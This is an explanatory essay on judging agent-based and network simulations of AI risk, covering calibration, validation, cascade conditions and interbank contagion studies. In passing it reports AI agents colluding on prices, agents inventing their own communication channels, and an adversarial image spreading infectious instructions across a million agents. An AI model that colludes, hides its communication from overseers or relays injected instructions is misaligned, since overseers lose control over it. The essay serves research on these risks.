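# Judging agent-based and network models of AI risk: prediction, validation and use in decisions

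## Agent-based and network models and the case for using them on AI risk

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual actors follow rules and interact, producing overall patterns. A network model represents how something, such as an infection, a bank default or a habit, spreads along the links between units. Researchers have applied such models to epidemics, financial markets and the decline of ancient settlements, and several groups now propose using them to study risks that arise when many AI systems act within society at once. An "agent" in an agent-based model is any simulated actor, such as a household or a firm, and not necessarily an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf.

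The Santa Fe Institute's *Agent-Based Modeling*, an illustrated history of the method, prominently features two games on a grid. In 1970 *Scientific American* presented the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many neighbouring cells are alive. A year later the economist Thomas Schelling used a similar grid to show that segregated neighbourhoods could form even if people had only a slight preference for neighbours like themselves and no policy enforced segregation. Schelling gets the credit, but the social scientist James Sakoda had built a checkerboard model of social interaction before him.

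### Two small examples

Suppose six firms, A to F, each decide once a quarter whether to replace their customer-service staff with an AI system. Each firm switches once the number of firms that have already switched reaches its threshold, and it never switches back. The thresholds are 0 for A, 1 for B and C, 3 for D, 4 for E and 6 for F. No firm has switched at the start, so only A switches in the first quarter. B and C switch in the second quarter, bringing the total to three. D switches in the third quarter and E in the fourth. The process stops there, because F needs six other firms to have switched and only five exist.

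In this program, the rule, the thresholds and the order of events together lead five of the six firms to replace their staff. No line of the program sets that total, and it would be hard to guess from the fact that only one firm wanted to switch at the outset.

In a simple network model, six AI agents exchange messages, and one of them has received a corrupted instruction. At each step, every agent that holds the instruction passes it to all the agents it is linked to. If five links join the agents in a chain and the instruction starts at one end, it reaches one more agent per step and takes five steps to reach all six. If the five links instead join one central agent to each of the others and the instruction starts at an outer agent, it reaches the centre in the first step and everyone else in the second. The number of agents, the number of links and the rule are the same in both cases,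 so the difference in speed comes from the pattern of connections.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI systems can cause harm through their interactions, uses the standard vocabulary of nodes (people, organisations, resources) and connections. It describes an experiment in which one adversarial image spread "infectious" instructions through a network of up to a million AI agents. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. A process that doubles at every step behaves this way, since twenty doublings turn one case into more than a million.

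The two kinds of model overlap. A modeller could put the six firms on a network, so that each one watches only its direct competitors, and the result would be both an agent-based model and a network model.

### Setting the numbers and checking the result

The thresholds in the first example are parameters, numbers in a model that somebody must set. Calibration means choosing their values so that the model's output matches known data. If the records of six real firms showed running totals of one, three and four switches over three quarters, the thresholds above would reproduce them exactly, but so would some others. E's threshold could be 5 or 50, for example, because E has not switched yet and either value gives the same totals.

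An out-of-sample test compares the model's output with data that the modeller did not use to build or calibrate the model. Here that data could be the fourth quarter, for which the model predicts a total of five. The test also needs a baseline, a simple forecasting rule that the model must beat to show that it adds anything. The baseline might be "no change", which gives four. If E does switch, the model has beaten the baseline on one observation, which is weak evidence but of the right type. The evidence is weaker still if the modeller had already seen the fourth quarter and could adjust E's threshold until the model gave the right answer. The strictest test therefore uses data that did not exist when the modeller finalised the model.

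Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when the inputs or assumptions change. If D's threshold rises from 3 to 4 and everything else stays the same, three firms have switched after the second quarter, D and E are both waiting for a fourth, and no more firms switch. Raising one threshold by one has cut the final total from five to three. In his lecture *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) counts this kind of exercise among the main advantages of writing a model down. He argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model, but its assumptions are hidden and nobody can systematically vary its parameters until it is written down.

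Validation is the broadest of these terms and the most disputed. It means checking whether a model represents the real system well enough for its stated purpose. RAND's *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* says this is relatively straightforward when a model rests on settled theory and reliable data, but that planners often have neither. Some modellers, including Epstein, avoid the word. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) reports the view that evidence can invalidate a complex computational model but can never fully validate it. It also notes a preference for "evaluation", partly because older terms suggest a single, lasting approval. That objection is fair, but "validation" remains the common word and does little harm as long as the model's purpose is stated alongside it.

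### What a model is for, and what its maker may claim

The purpose matters because a model that is good enough for one use can be inadequate for another. People mostly want simulations of AI risk for four purposes. The table applies each to the six firms.

| Purpose | What the modeller has to show | What the modeller may then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Repeated success, against a baseline, on data unknown when the model was fixed, and the conditions under which the model works | "Five of these six firms will have switched by the end of the year", with a stated margin of error |
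| Explaining a mechanism | Plausible rules that reproduce an observed pattern, and still do so after small changes to the set-up | "Imitation could have produced the switches we saw"; another mechanism may fit as well |
| Exploring possibilities | Many runs over a wide range of assumptions, with carefully checked code | "Under these rules, a small change in one threshold can halt the spread"; this is a finding about the model, and for real firms only a hypothesis |
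| Illustrating an idea | One clear run | "Near-universal switching is possible even if only one firm wants it at first"; nothing follows about how likely it is |

Schelling's grid belongs in the last row. It refuted the assumption that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice by providing a single counterexample. It did not establish what caused segregation in any actual city, and strong prejudice may well have been the cause.

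Problems arise when people move a model up the table without new evidence. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book for the Club of Rome, presented a simulation of total world population, industry and resources, with no individual actors, in which delayed feedback led to collapse. The book cautioned that its graphs were not exact predictions, but it also described the model as developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers, without making clear what use. Both admirers and critics went on to treat the graphs as forecasts.

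Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, among them guiding data collection, exposing core uncertainties and disciplining the policy debate. His best-known point is that explaining differs from predicting. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes but can't be used to predict when and where the next one will happen. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009), a reply in the same journal, rejects the idea that predictive capacity should matter little when judging an explanation. It attributes this idea to a mistaken fear that agent-based models need defending against the complaint that they do not forecast.

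Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a prediction. Plate tectonics does not predict when the next earthquake will happen, but it implies that earthquakes cluster along plate boundaries, which the seismic record could have contradicted. An explanation that no observation could contradict would be much weaker. So modellers who claim that their mechanism operates in the world should still identify some observable consequence of it, even if they don't claim to forecast. One of Epstein's sixteen reasons, bounding outcomes to plausible ranges, is also closer to forecasting than his list suggests. A range is a claim about the world, and it is wrong if the model omits a process that would push the outcome outside it.

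The same goes for a conditional projection, a statement of what would happen if a given scenario held. Anyone who makes one needs evidence that the model gets the consequences right, even though they don't claim that the scenario will occur.

An untested model can still be useful. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) observed that many models in policy analysis cannot be adequately validated and that the central models of combat are almost entirely unvalidated, but that analysts can still use them fruitfully. He conceded that the field had no theory of how to use such models or what value to put on their results.

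*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market in which AI agents bid for gig work, and finds that open bidding and flat-fee contracts speed up a fall in wages. The paper calls its simulation a stylised testbed and disclaims quantitative forecasts, but it does claim to identify "directional effects". If those effects are meant to apply to real markets, the claim goes beyond what an exploratory model can support. The simulation leaves out legal frameworks and worker protections, such as a wage floor, which could stop the fall.

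### Why people propose these models for AI risk

The case for using agent-based and network models on AI risk starts with the fact that developers mostly test one AI system at a time, while some harms appear only when systems interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm across a network. Its examples include German petrol stations, many of which adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together. Testing any one of these algorithms alone could easily have found no problem.

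The survey also reports its own small experiment on how errors accumulate. GPT-3.5, a now superseded language model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first it could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions about an article, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer less than 60%. A constant loss of about 6% per rewrite would produce that drop, and an evaluator who checked only one rewrite might well have accepted a 6% loss.

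The survey uses such cases to argue for predictive simulations of AI networks, especially agent-based models, as a way to investigate how a network's size and structure affect its behaviour. It calls the tension between fidelity and tractability the fundamental challenge, since a model has to be close enough to the world to predict it but simple enough to analyse.

Other proposals stem from a larger worry about gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in economic, political and cultural roles. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if developers succeed in aligning each AI system with their intentions, because the loss comes from how institutions respond to one another. They call for a better characterisation of multi-agent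 dynamics at the scale of a civilisation. If their hypothesis is right, tests of single systems will not reveal the problem, and it will be hard to study without some model of the whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also describes understanding the dynamics of gradual disempowerment as valuable.

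Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's co-authors, turned the call into a list of projects, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025). He includes "simulating entire civilizations" and notes that experiments with hundreds of interacting agents are now possible. In most such experiments, a large language model produces each agent's decisions, in place of written rules. Douglas wants to know how far ideas spread through groups of AIs, what selection pressures their interactions create, and how well such groups escape from bad but stable situations. He thinks an empirical understanding of dynamics at this scale is close to a precondition for a good outcome, though he allows that just finding out which experiments are worth running is still useful work. He also complains that many existing attempts at modelling take property rights and similar foundations of society as given. This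 matters for simulation because a model with fixed property rights cannot show people losing them.

The most ambitious proposal is Explore Policy, a policy simulator that Jonas Kgomo, Echo Huang and colleagues are developing. They object to AI forecasts that extend trend lines, rely on intuitions about what political leaders will do, or give a probability of catastrophe without the conditions that would lead to it. They want to simulate how researchers, companies, governments, workers and consumers respond to AI and to one another instead. A user could vary the starting conditions, or set a target, such as a probability of AI takeover above 90%, and have the program search for paths that lead to it.

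Their criticism of unconditional percentages is good, but their evidence for the alternative is much weaker. They cite an accidental epidemic in the online game *World of Warcraft*, a simulated village of 25 language-model agents, and a commercial survival game. These show that simulated worlds can produce lifelike and surprising behaviour, but not that the behaviour matches what a real society would do. The search for paths to a target is similarly limited, because it can find only the paths that the model's rules allow. They also give results for two imaginary societies, one equal and one unequal, in which AI adoption reaches 85% and 35% respectively and both courses become irreversible by the third year. They state that these cases are "not from real simulations", yet they draw policy implications from them as confidently as if they were findings. Judged by the table above, the cases are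 illustrations of a model that nobody has run.

### The missing society

All these proposals face the same difficulty. The society that they would simulate does not yet exist.

Parts of a society run largely by AI have begun to appear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* points to projects in which AI agents earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) proposes to study communities of AI agents for their own sake rather than as stand-ins for human ones. Modellers can therefore observe how present-day AI agents interact and fit models to that behaviour. But gradual disempowerment concerns a society in which AI systems fill most of the economic and political roles that people fill now. Modellers have little evidence for setting the parameters of such a model, and no outcome to check its result against. In the example of the six firms, the forecast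 depended on the threshold of a firm that had not yet acted, and the model's perfect fit over three quarters revealed almost nothing about that threshold. In a simulation of a civilisation run largely by AI, most of the thresholds that matter belong to actors that have not yet acted.

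## Choosing the agents, their rules and their connections

Before setting a threshold, a modeller has to decide who the actors are, what kind of rule each one follows and which of them can affect one another. These choices often determine the conclusion before the model is run.

### Too many ways to be irrational

In the example of the six firms, each threshold could be any whole number from 0 to 6, which allows 117,649 combinations for this one form of rule. Under a different rule, a firm might copy its most profitable competitor or wait until staff costs pass some limit. It might also reconsider every week rather than every quarter.

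Economists have long objected to this freedom. Conventional economic models assume that people do the best they can, given their goals and information. This assumption is often false, but it narrows the modeller's options, because there are usually only a few best choices for a given goal and set of information. A modeller who drops it has to choose among countless worse ways of behaving, with no general theory for doing so.

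Critics often call this the "wilderness of bounded rationality" and credit the phrase to the economist Christopher Sims, but his *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980) warned of the wilderness of "disequilibrium economics", meaning models in which prices adjust too slowly to balance supply and demand. Firms in such a model respond to shortages as well as to prices, so anything that affects how much people want to work can also affect how many workers firms want, and the modeller has little basis for leaving any of these influences out. Sims was mainly criticising the large conventional models of the day. He thought that many of their restrictions came from the builders' own intuitive psychology and sociology rather than from economic theory. Conventional models can therefore have this problem too, though it is severe in agent-based ones.

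Farmer (2025), in *Quantitative agent-based models*, concedes that the rules in agent-based models are ad hoc, but he lists several ways to tie them to evidence:

- Some rules are obvious, or an institution dictates them. One of his models has a bank that adjusts its borrowing as the Basel II banking regulations recommend.
- Psychologists and sociologists may already have studied similar decisions in experiments, field studies or surveys.
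- Records of individual choices, known as micro-data, can show what people did. Farmer and his colleagues used US census data on housing choices, broken down by income and wealth, to model the Washington DC housing market.
- Real people can take the place of the simulated actors in a slowed-down run, and the modeller can then copy what they do. Farmer thinks this is promising but largely unexplored.
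- A learning algorithm can train the actors to pursue goals that the modeller gives them.

He also says that people selling a house ask about 5% more than similar houses have recently sold for, cut the price by about 10% if the house hasn't sold after a month or so, and keep cutting until it sells or they give up. Economists wouldn't derive this rule from first principles, but anyone with sales records can check it.

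Assuming that agents make the best choices also has a drawback. It describes behaviour well when the problem is easy but badly when it is hard, as it is in the situations that people want to simulate for AI risk. Farmer recalls that he and his friends gave up noughts and crosses once they had worked out how the second player could always force a draw, but nobody has worked out an equivalent strategy for chess.

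*Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) proposes automating part of the choice of rules. The modeller still chooses the pattern to explain and the building blocks for the rules, but a program evolves rules that generate the pattern. However, very different rules may reproduce the same pattern equally well.

The evidence for agents' rules is uneven in models of AI risk. Researchers can run experiments on current AI agents far more cheaply than on people. But there are few records of how governments or company boards decide whether to hand their authority to an AI system, and gradual disempowerment depends on such decisions.

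### Rules that change when the policy changes

Even a rule estimated from excellent data can fail once somebody acts on it. This objection is known as the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas. His 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* examines the standard way of testing a policy on a model, which is to estimate the model's parameters from past data, feed in a different policy and compare the results. The comparison is meaningful only if the parameters stay the same under the new policy. But the parameters summarise decisions that depend on people's expectations, and a new policy gives people reason to change those expectations.

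His easiest example is consumer spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people spend 90% of any change in income that they expect to last and save any windfall. If windfalls account for two thirds of the variation in income, a statistician will find that spending rises by only 30 cents for each extra dollar of income. That finding describes the past correctly, but if the government introduces a permanent tax cut and people recognise it as permanent, they will spend 90 cents of each dollar, three times what a model based on that finding predicts.

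Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well in the short term, but argued that this was irrelevant to whether they could evaluate policies. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them for recent errors. This helps with next quarter's forecast but doesn't show what would happen under an untried policy.

The critique applies to simulations of AI governance. Firm D, which switches after three others have, may be waiting because it fears lawsuits. A law that limits its liability could lower its threshold to 0, and a simulation that tests the law with the threshold fixed at 3 would miss the law's main effect. AI agents may also behave differently after a new regulation, and a developer that responds with an update can change the behaviour of a very large number of them at once.

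Farmer has two replies to Lucas. The first is that some rules don't need to change when policy does. A trader who buys whatever looks undervalued will keep doing so under any policy, though the trades will differ. Where that isn't enough, the modeller can train the simulated actors under the old policy, train them again under the new one, and compare the results. Farmer admits that there are many possible learning algorithms and that nobody knows which best matches how people learn. Training the actors therefore answers Lucas but revives the first complaint, about arbitrary rules, because the modeller has to choose an algorithm. That choice might be easier for AI agents than for people, since the agents' developers know how they were trained, but outside modellers usually know much less.

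### Conclusions written into the rules

Suppose two simulated agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each scores 3 points. If neither does, each scores 1. If only one cooperates, it scores 0 and the other scores 5. Refusing scores more whatever the other agent does, so agents that consider only each round's score will learn to refuse. Now suppose the modeller adds a bonus of 3 points for cooperating, perhaps to speed up training. Cooperating then scores 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator, and 3 rather than 1 against a refuser, so the agents learn to cooperate. Any bonus above 2 would have the same effect. Reporting that cooperation "emerged" would be wrong, because the modeller's bonus made it the higher-scoring choice.

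All simulation results follow from assumptions, but a model is less informative when its main result is little more than a restatement of one of them. Schelling's grid avoids this problem because none of its simulated residents is programmed to prefer a segregated city. In the cooperation example, a reader can check for the problem by removing the bonus and running the program again, provided that the modeller has published the code and mentioned the bonus.

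Some built-in conclusions are harder to notice. Under their rule, the six firms never switch back, so the number with human customer-service staff can never rise. This does no harm in an illustration of how a switch spreads. But anyone who used the same rule in a simulation of gradual disempowerment would find that the loss of human influence was permanent, because the rule guarantees that result before the simulation is run.

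### What counts as an agent

A more radical argument, made within the AI safety community in 2026, is that AI may change what the actors in a society are. According to this argument, many disagreements that seem to be about how fast AI will improve come from different assumptions about who the main actors will be: individual humans, institutions, AI models, or groups of humans and AIs. Each assumption suggests different dangers and remedies.

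In Conway's Game of Life, the only way to learn a pattern's exact future is generally to run the program, though some things, such as a limit on how fast the population can grow, can be known without a full run. Economists rely on similar shortcuts when they use aggregates like GDP to summarize millions of separate decisions. These aggregates work while the future resembles the past and effects stay roughly proportional to their causes. They fail in a bank run, where each withdrawal makes the next more likely. The "flash crash" of 2010 showed that even simple trading algorithms could produce a sudden collapse, and current AI agents can also read the news, plan and coordinate.

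Modellers can't simulate everything, and almost all of them simplify by fixing the list of actors at the start. With AI, that list may change. A person who directs several AI systems may come to act more like a company. One link in a supply chain may turn into a business with its own goals. Copies of a single AI model in different organisations might coordinate without exchanging a message, because they reason alike. If companies change this much, it is unclear what a labour shortage would mean, or whether the usual assumption that firms pursue profit would still be useful.

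In practice, this means people should put less effort into predicting how society will change and more into designing institutions that can adapt to unforeseen changes. Simulation would still have a role in testing those designs. The models would need to treat agents as processes that can merge, split and redraw their boundaries. Slime moulds and other biological examples of distributed decision-making might show how to do this.

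The point about fixed lists of actors is good, and few proposals for simulating AI risk address it. The appeal to the Game of Life is weaker, because decision-makers rarely need the exact future of every unit, and a range or a probability is often enough. Designing for adaptability still involves prediction, since calling an institution adaptable means predicting that it would keep working under a range of conditions. A simulation can support that claim only if there is evidence that it represents those conditions properly. Engineers trust wind tunnels, for example, because they have compared the results with aircraft in flight.

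### A worked example: cascades on a network

Connections can matter as much as rules. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) wanted to explain why a system that has absorbed many shocks sometimes collapses after another that looks the same. In his basic model, any two units are linked with the same small probability, and each unit has z neighbours on average. All units start in the same state, and then one switches. Every other unit switches once at least a fraction f of its neighbours have done so, and never switches back.

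The condition for a large cascade takes five steps to derive:

1. Early on, a unit will have at most one neighbour that has switched. If it has k neighbours in total, that one makes up a fraction 1/k of them. The unit therefore switches only if 1/k is at least f, which means that k is no larger than K, the whole part of 1/f. Watts calls such units "vulnerable".
2. A link is more likely to lead to a unit with many neighbours, since such a unit has more links leading to it. If p(k) is the share of units with k neighbours, the chance that a random link leads to one of them is k × p(k) / z.
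3. If that unit is vulnerable, it switches, and this exposes its other k − 1 neighbours.
4. Each link that the switch travels along therefore opens up, on average, R new links through vulnerable units, where R is the sum of (k − 1) × k × p(k) / z over all values of k up to K.
5. In this type of network the number of neighbours follows a Poisson distribution, for which k × (k − 1) × p(k) equals z² × p(k − 2). The sum then simplifies to R = z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ K − 2).

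R works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. A switch that starts with one unit dies out if R is below 1 and can spread through much of the network if R is above 1. The table gives R for five versions of the model.

| Average neighbours (z) | Rule | K | R | Large cascade possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Switch when 18% of neighbours have | 5 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 5 | Switch when 21% of neighbours have | 4 | 0.62 | No |
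| 6 | Switch when 18% of neighbours have | 5 | 0.91 | No |
| 5 | Half the units switch at 11%, half at 31% | 9 and 3 | 2.27 | Yes |
| 5 | Switch when any one neighbour has | No limit | 5.00 | Yes |

For a cascade that is just starting, the first two rows differ only in how units with exactly five neighbours behave. One neighbour in five is 20%, which is enough under the first rule but not under the second. These units make up about 18% of the network, but they contribute 0.70 of the 1.33. If a survey put the threshold at 20%, give or take one percentage point, a modeller could not tell which of the two rows described the system.

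The third row shows that an extra neighbour per unit can make the network safer, because each neighbour then counts for less. This result depends on the threshold being a fraction of neighbours, which Watts chose because a decision-maker who receives more signals gives less weight to each one. That is plausible for firms that watch their competitors, but much less so for AI agents that pass on a corrupted instruction, where one contact may be enough, as in the last row. If one contact is enough, more links can only help the spread. Whether a dense network looks safe or dangerous therefore depends on a choice the modeller made before collecting any data on links.

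In the fourth row the average threshold is still 21%, but a cascade becomes possible because half the units have lower thresholds. Watts found more generally that networks were less stable when thresholds varied more, but more stable when the number of neighbours varied more. A modeller who gives every actor the average threshold can therefore completely miss the risk of a cascade.

Watts checked the condition against simulations of 10,000 units, and the two agreed closely but not perfectly. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports that in networks of this size large cascades also occur well inside the region where the theory rules them out. The theory assumes that the switch spreads only through connected clusters of vulnerable units, but in a finite network it can also pass from one cluster to another. An R below 1 therefore does not rule out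 a large cascade in a finite network.

Past stability is also weak reassurance. In 1,000 random trials close to the upper limit on z, Watts saw only one large cascade, but it spread through almost the whole system, and the shock that started it looked like all the others. He also found that the best-connected units in sparse networks were much more likely than average ones to start a cascade, but that this difference disappeared in dense networks. A regulator deciding which AI agents to watch most closely would therefore need to know whether their network was sparse or dense.

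### What happened when the links were guesses

Watts could choose his links because his network was imaginary, but researchers who study contagion between banks want to know about real networks. If one bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money, and any bank whose losses exceed its capital fails too, which may bring down others. Simulating this requires a list of how much each bank has lent to each of the others, and many countries have no complete list. Balance sheets give only each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, so for a hundred banks there are 200 totals and 9,900 possible loans.

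Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, reviewed more than 15 such studies. The standard way to estimate the missing loans between banks was maximum entropy, which assumes that every bank spreads its lending as evenly as the totals allow. This is reasonable if one knows nothing about the market, but it links almost every bank to every other. Real banks lend to only a few others, and many small banks deal only with large ones.

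In a small example, four banks each lend 30 to other banks and borrow 30 from them. Their balance sheets are the same whether each bank lends 10 to each of the others or the banks form two pairs and each lends 30 to its partner. If one bank fails and its lenders recover nothing, the other three banks lose 10 each in the first case, while in the second case the failed bank's partner loses 30 and the other two lose nothing.

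| Capital of each bank | Further failures if lending is even | Further failures if banks lend in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 |

With capital of 12, assuming even lending misses a failure that would happen if the banks lent in pairs. With capital of 8, it predicts the collapse of the whole system when lending in pairs would cause only one further failure. Upper expected this bias in general, with maximum entropy making contagion look less likely but more severe than it is. Italian data fit this view, as assuming even lending understated contagion when lenders lost little on each failed loan and overstated it when they lost a lot. Dutch data did not fit, because the method understated contagion compared with two sets of reported loans. So a modeller can't correct for the bias by adjusting the result in a known direction.

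Other assumptions mattered at least as much. In a study of Germany, banks holding 76% of the system's assets failed in the worst case. Cancelling out the loans that pairs of banks had made to each other reduced this to less than 10%. Including the guarantees behind many German banks instead reduced it to 15%. A Dutch study found a similarly dramatic worst case, but it treated the entire European banking system outside the Netherlands as a single bank that failed. Even with good data on links, a modeller can go wrong by making the agents too alike. *Cascades in real interbank markets*, which uses data on actual loans, notes that earlier findings point to limitations in simulations with banks of equal size.

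The 2008 financial crisis exposed two further problems. Most of the studies simulated the unexpected failure of a single bank, although most banking crises begin with a shock that hits several banks at once. The simulated banks also did not react when their partners got into trouble, whereas real banks cut credit lines and stopped renewing loans, which can cause a weak bank to fail. Upper reports that no major institution failed because of direct losses on its loans to Lehman Brothers. The damage spread in ways that the models left out, including a general reluctance to lend and a run on money market funds. As far as he knew, the models had played no significant part in any policy decision during the crisis.

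He still found them useful for identifying banks that could spread contagion. In his own work on German data, some banks appeared as possible triggers however he specified the model. A study of Mexico found that the failure of certain small banks could bring down others, a risk that supervisors had probably overlooked. A list of dangerous units that stays the same under different assumptions is more trustworthy than any single estimate of the damage, and it may be all a supervisor needs to decide where to look more closely.

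### Links between AI agents, and the models they share

Some countries have credit registers that record most loans between banks, but there seems to be no public equivalent that records which AI agents exchange messages, pay one another or act on one another's output. Companies that host agents have some of this information in their logs, but each only for its own customers. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe research on the subject as just beginning. They identify risks by constructing scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare, and they developed a graphical notation for showing how the agents connect. This is a sensible way to find out what might go wrong, but the researchers imagined the links in the drawings.

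In one of the scenarios, agents in the electricity grid develop their own way of communicating. If real agents did this, even a complete record of the links that engineers had designed would omit some that mattered. Bank lending is easier to map because banks know whom they have lent to.

Most network models also assume that agents make mistakes independently, a problem that better data on links would not solve. Many AI agents run on the same AI model, so they may fail in the same cases. Suppose 100 agents each have a 5% chance of mishandling some unusual request. If their errors are independent, the chance that 20 or more fail together is less than one in a million. If they all run on one model and fail in exactly the same cases, there is a 5% chance that all 100 fail at once. Tests of individual agents would give an error rate of 5% either way.

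A shared fault also undermines the cascade condition, which holds only when the first shock is tiny compared with the network. In the second row of the cascade table, R is 0.62, so a switch that starts with one unit should die out. Suppose instead that a faulty update switches a random 5% of the units at once, while the rule, the threshold and the links stay the same. A unit with eight neighbours switches once two of them have, and the chance that at least two are in the faulty group is already about 6%. Each unit that switches makes others more likely to switch. In a very large network, the chance that a given neighbour has switched rises from 5% to about 10%, 17%, 30% and 56% over successive rounds, and keeps rising until almost every unit has switched.

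In Upper's review of banking studies, contagion was much more likely when a common shock had already weakened the banks, and a study that ignored the correlations between banks would have considerably underestimated the probability of a systemic crisis. Most of the studies made only one bank fail at a time. A simulation of AI risk that makes agents fail one at a time is likely to understate the danger for the same reason.

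One advantage of agents sharing an underlying model is that the modeller can learn something about all of them by measuring one. How much is uncertain, because the agents can have different instructions, tools and memories. Modellers can easily program the agents to behave fully independently or identically, but the truth is probably somewhere in between. To find out where, researchers would have to give many deployed agents the same unusual situations and count how often they fail together.

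## Fitting the model to data

After choosing the actors, rules and links, the modeller has to give the parameters values. It is best to measure them, as modellers can do with house sellers' price cuts. Failing that, an expert's estimate may do. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) mentions a model of the UK economy during the pandemic that used educated guesses for changes in consumer spending. If nobody has measured a parameter or can sensibly guess it, the modeller has to infer from known outcomes which values could have produced them.

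### Calibrating the six firms

The example of the six firms is small enough to calibrate completely, and the steps are the same as for a large model:

1. Choose the target data. Here they are the records of who switched in each of the first three quarters: A, then B and C, then D.
2. Define a distance between simulated and real data. A simple one is the number of firms whose simulated record differs from the real one.
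3. Search the parameter space. A computer can quickly try every combination of thresholds from 0 to 6.
4. Report the uncertainty that remains. Exactly 18 combinations have a distance of zero. A's threshold must be 0 and B's and C's must be 1, but D's can be 2 or 3, and E's and F's can each be 4, 5 or 6.

In 8 of these 18 combinations, no other firm ever switches. In 4, the total rises to five, and in the other 6, every firm eventually switches. A modeller who stopped at the first perfect fit could have reported any of these outcomes as the forecast.

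Turning the counts into probabilities gives a 44% chance that the process stops at four firms, but that figure depends on the range of thresholds the modeller allowed. If thresholds can go up to 9, the chance rises to 69% without any new evidence about the firms. It rises because a firm with any threshold above 5 never switches, and the wider range includes more such thresholds.

Researchers can rarely test every combination of parameter values in larger models. Ten parameters with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, which would take over 300 years to test at one run per second. Most models also include chance events, so each combination needs many runs.

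### The main methods and their costs

Economists who build agent-based models have often tried to match stylised facts, broad regularities that appear in many datasets. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) discusses a common version called indirect calibration. The modeller writes plausible rules, runs the model with many parameter settings and keeps the settings that reproduce the facts. In the working-paper version, Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta cite the Beveridge curve, the tendency of unemployment to be lower when there are more job vacancies, as an example. This method needs little data, but they warn that a very general fact may rule out hardly any settings.

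The method of simulated moments is more exact. The modeller picks several statistics, known as moments, such as the average and the variability of unemployment. A computer then looks for the parameters θ that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the real and simulated values:

distance(θ) = w₁ × (real₁ − simulated₁(θ))² + w₂ × (real₂ − simulated₂(θ))² + …

The weights can decide which setting fits best. Suppose one setting misses average unemployment by half a percentage point but matches its variability exactly, while another matches the average but misses the variability by one point. With equal weights, the first setting fits better, with a total squared error of 0.25 against 1. But statisticians usually give more weight to quantities they have measured more precisely. If they know the average to within 0.1 points and the variability to within 1 point, the weights are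 100 and 1, and the second setting fits better, with a weighted total of 1 against 25.

Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, list three drawbacks of fitting a model by matching its moments to those of the data. The search for the closest match is usually only approximate, the choice of moments is arbitrary and can change the estimates, and each parameter setting needs many runs of the model. Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior*, add that the estimates are much less precise than those from methods based on the likelihood, the probability that the model would produce the observed data. For most agent-based models, however, nobody can write down the likelihood.

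Approximate Bayesian computation gets around this by running the model many times. The modeller first states which parameter values seem plausible (the prior), then draws settings from that range, runs the model with each and keeps those whose output is close enough to the data. The exercise with the six firms did this, except that it tried every setting and accepted only perfect matches. The method produces a set of values, which shows how much uncertainty remains. Its drawbacks are the number of runs it needs and the influence of the prior. Fagiolo and colleagues warn that when the data barely distinguish between values, the prior can make an estimate look better supported by the data than it is. The jump from 44% to 69% shows how much the prior can matter.

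To save computing time, modellers increasingly use machine-learned surrogates. They run the real model with a limited number of settings, train a program to predict its output, and use that program to search for settings that fit the data. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, say that a single calibration may take thousands of runs and that surrogates can cut the number by orders of magnitude. Fagiolo and colleagues describe a test on a model of economic growth in which a surrogate classified more than 80% of settings correctly after relatively few real runs. The surrogate's mistakes could still matter, because a small change in settings can abruptly change an agent-based model's output. In Watts's cascade model, raising the threshold from 18% to 21% made a large cascade impossible, and a surrogate that smoothed over this jump would miss the model's most important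 feature.

Some newer methods train a neural network to estimate a range of likely parameter values directly from data. To check such a network, researchers simulate data with known parameters and see whether the known values fall within the network's ranges as often as they should. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) applies this check to a model of a financial market, but notes that passing it does not show that the estimates are accurate overall.

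No estimation method is best in general. Carrella (2021), in *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters*, tried nine algorithms on 41 simulation models. The best algorithm varied even between parameters of the same model, and each algorithm failed on at least one parameter that could have been estimated. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona think that the choice of data to match is more important, and that modellers often overlook it. In a labour market model, for example, unemployment rates and wages may reveal little about how hard people look for work, whereas the length of their job searches would help. In the example of the six firms, 3,240 combinations would fit perfectly instead of 18 if the modeller knew only the totals for each quarter and not which firms had switched.

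### Too many parameters and too many explanations

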